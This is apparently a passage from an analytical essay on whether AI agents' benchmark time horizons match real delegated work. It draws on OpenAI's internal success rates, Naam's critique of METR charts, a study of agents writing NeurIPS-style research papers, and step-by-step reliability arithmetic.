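| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

OpenAI warns that some of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate, as Infobae reports in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). The effect could be large. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring, where agents succeed 79 percent of the time, and code for running models, where they succeed 25 percent of the time. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to half of them, the overall success rate rises from 36 to 52 percent even though the agents haven't improved. Changes in delegation can also lower the rate, because people tend to hand over harder tasks once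 they trust an agent with easy ones.

Google DeepMind published a similar chart, for a single period, when it announced its Gemini 4 Argon model. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates from the two companies' data that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

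### Naam's case against the charts

Naam argues that these figures contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. He converted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the 80% time horizon it should have on METR's chart. The converted horizons were roughly nine hours at OpenAI and six at Google, which are 33 and 41 times the real figures. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times too high. He also finds that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose far more slowly from June to October than the charts predicted.

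He says the chart-makers, whom he doesn't accuse of dishonesty, had to use tasks a computer can score, and such tasks are tidier than real work. Lee makes the same point about workplaces, where it's often unclear what needs doing and the goal may change along the way.

However, the human times in this comparison may not be measured on the same basis. METR times newcomers to a project, who in its own test took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a task would take a person. If those estimates assume an experienced member of staff, a 16-minute task at OpenAI might take between 80 minutes and nearly five hours on METR's scale. That would shrink the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam allows for a difference of up to ten times between the two measures, which still leaves a gap of about threefold.

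The required success rate affects his claim about growth even more. METR's formula can be fitted roughly to OpenAI's published success rates, using 2.8 hours as the typical length of the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 18 months |

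By this calculation, agents got much better at finishing long tasks some of the time but hardly any better at finishing short tasks reliably. The 80 percent row is less certain because it depends on the curve continuing down to tasks far shorter than two hours, though it agrees with Naam's finding of slow growth. But someone who looked only at the 50 percent row would conclude that performance on real work was following METR's chart with a delay, since METR's own doubling time was about four months.

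Some of the people who make these charts had expected a gap between test results and real work. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (May 2025), Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked why AI hadn't automated most hour-long work if its time horizon was an hour. He answered that METR's horizon applies to software tasks at a 50 percent success rate, and that most jobs require context the model lacks. He also repeated his colleague Tamay Besiroglu's point that if researchers had used chess to measure time horizons, AI of the early 1990s would have appeared able to do tasks lasting hours or days.

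In the comments, Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's 2025 paper, broadly agreed that horizons depend on the domain. He predicted that AI models would find tests closer to economically valuable work harder by a constant factor, but would improve on them at similar rates. OpenAI's results roughly fit that prediction at 50 percent but not at 80 percent.

Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, where METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. He notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of that acceleration to increased spending and other inputs. METR's estimate is also for well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show how quickly agents are improving at the messier work in Naam's comparison.

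His evidence is a strong reason not to read METR's chart as showing the length of job an employer can hand over to AI. It gives weaker support to the claim that progress on real work is slow, because that claim depends on the 80 percent threshold and on one company's changing mix of tasks.

### Research that the original authors graded

The success rates at OpenAI include many routine tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could carry out a whole research project. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet published. The papers were about the personas that language models adopt and how to detect changes in the data given to a certain kind of model.

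For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, access to the web and separate funds for computing. It didn't see the human paper. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work on the conference's scale from 1 to 6. They gave its personas paper a 2 and its other paper a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the human researchers.

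But they dropped their best ideas after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

The agents could also find many of their own mistakes. They had copies of the model review their drafts, and these copies raised many of the same objections as the human experts. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the copies never recommended acceptance. The agents needed to start again with a different design, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

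Rejection alone is weak evidence, since a second committee would reject about half of the papers a conference accepts. The reviewers' detailed reasons matter more. One reviewer objected that an agent had tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own approach to defend. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra.

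METR also tried measuring research ability by comparing how much the same improvement costs when people make it and when agents do. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent gain in speed. With up to $10,000 per run, Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, while two older models gained nothing. The agents were cheaper than people only for small improvements, up to a budget of at most $3,300.

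Unlike the conference papers, the speed contest has a score that a computer can check, so a lack of clear feedback can't explain why the agents fell behind there. Volunteers had already made dozens of improvements before the agents started, and the remaining improvements probably required better ideas.

### One weak step in a long job

A system can do well on most parts of a job and still fail at the job. Suppose a job has ten steps, the system gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the system succeeds at the whole job about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10).

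If an agent gets nine steps of a ten-step job right 99 percent of the time but the tenth only 20 percent of the time, it completes the whole job about 18 percent of the time. Making the nine strong steps perfect would raise that only to 20 percent. A benchmark that averaged the ten steps would score the agent at 91 percent, which could easily be above the human baseline.

An agent is more likely to succeed at a real job if someone notices mistakes and corrects them. In the job with ten equal steps, an agent that caught and fixed half of its errors would succeed 78 percent of the time instead of 60 percent.

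Mollick calls such weak steps bottlenecks, and in One Useful Thing he gives an example from medicine. Cochrane reviews combine medical studies to establish what the evidence shows about a treatment. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve of them in two days, work that would normally take people about twelve years in total. The system screened more than 146,000 citations and was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email a study's authors for unpublished data.

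Those limits accounted for less than 1 percent of the errors. Mollick concludes that an expert still has to handle the exceptions, so nobody can fully automate the reviews. That is right if every review must be complete, but it hardly limits how much faster the work could become. Even if the exceptions took 1 percent of the original twelve years, a person would need only about six weeks for all twelve reviews.

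Checking and redoing AI's work can use up most of the time it saves. A GDPval task took a professional 404 minutes on average, and GPT-5 was 90 times as fast. But an expert needed 109 minutes to check GPT-5's work, and had to redo the task whenever the work wasn't good enough. With both included, trying GPT-5 once was 1.12 times as fast as working without it. If GPT-5 had never failed but experts had still checked everything, it would have been about 3.6 times as fast.

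The same arithmetic supports a more optimistic argument. In the job with one step at 20 percent, raising that step to 95 percent lifts the success rate for the whole job from 18 to 87 percent. The sudden advances that Mollick expects could happen this way. A trend in completed jobs could therefore look nearly flat for years and then rise steeply, and low RLI scores don't rule out such a rise.

An employer may not have to wait for AI to improve, because a person can do the weak step. In the job with nine strong steps, a person who gets the tenth right 95 percent of the time brings the success rate to the same 87 percent. Some bottlenecks, however, lie outside the work. AI may propose drugs ten times as fast, but researchers still have to recruit patients for clinical trials and wait for the results.

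Employers can also reorganise work around what AI does well. Ho points out that automating tasks has often required this. To automate email fully, for instance, a company might have to record employees' conversations to give the AI a record of what they had agreed, which would raise privacy and security problems.

Two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once during peak periods, Infobae reports. If each agent has a 35 percent chance of finishing the same long task, and their failures are independent, at least one of four will succeed about 82 percent of the time. The real gain is smaller, because agents that share a model will often fail in the same way and the researcher still has to recognise which result is right.

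In an internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. This doesn't show that the model can do everything the engineer can, because researchers can give the model the work it does well and do the rest themselves. AI could therefore become more useful than a colleague well before it can do that colleague's whole job.
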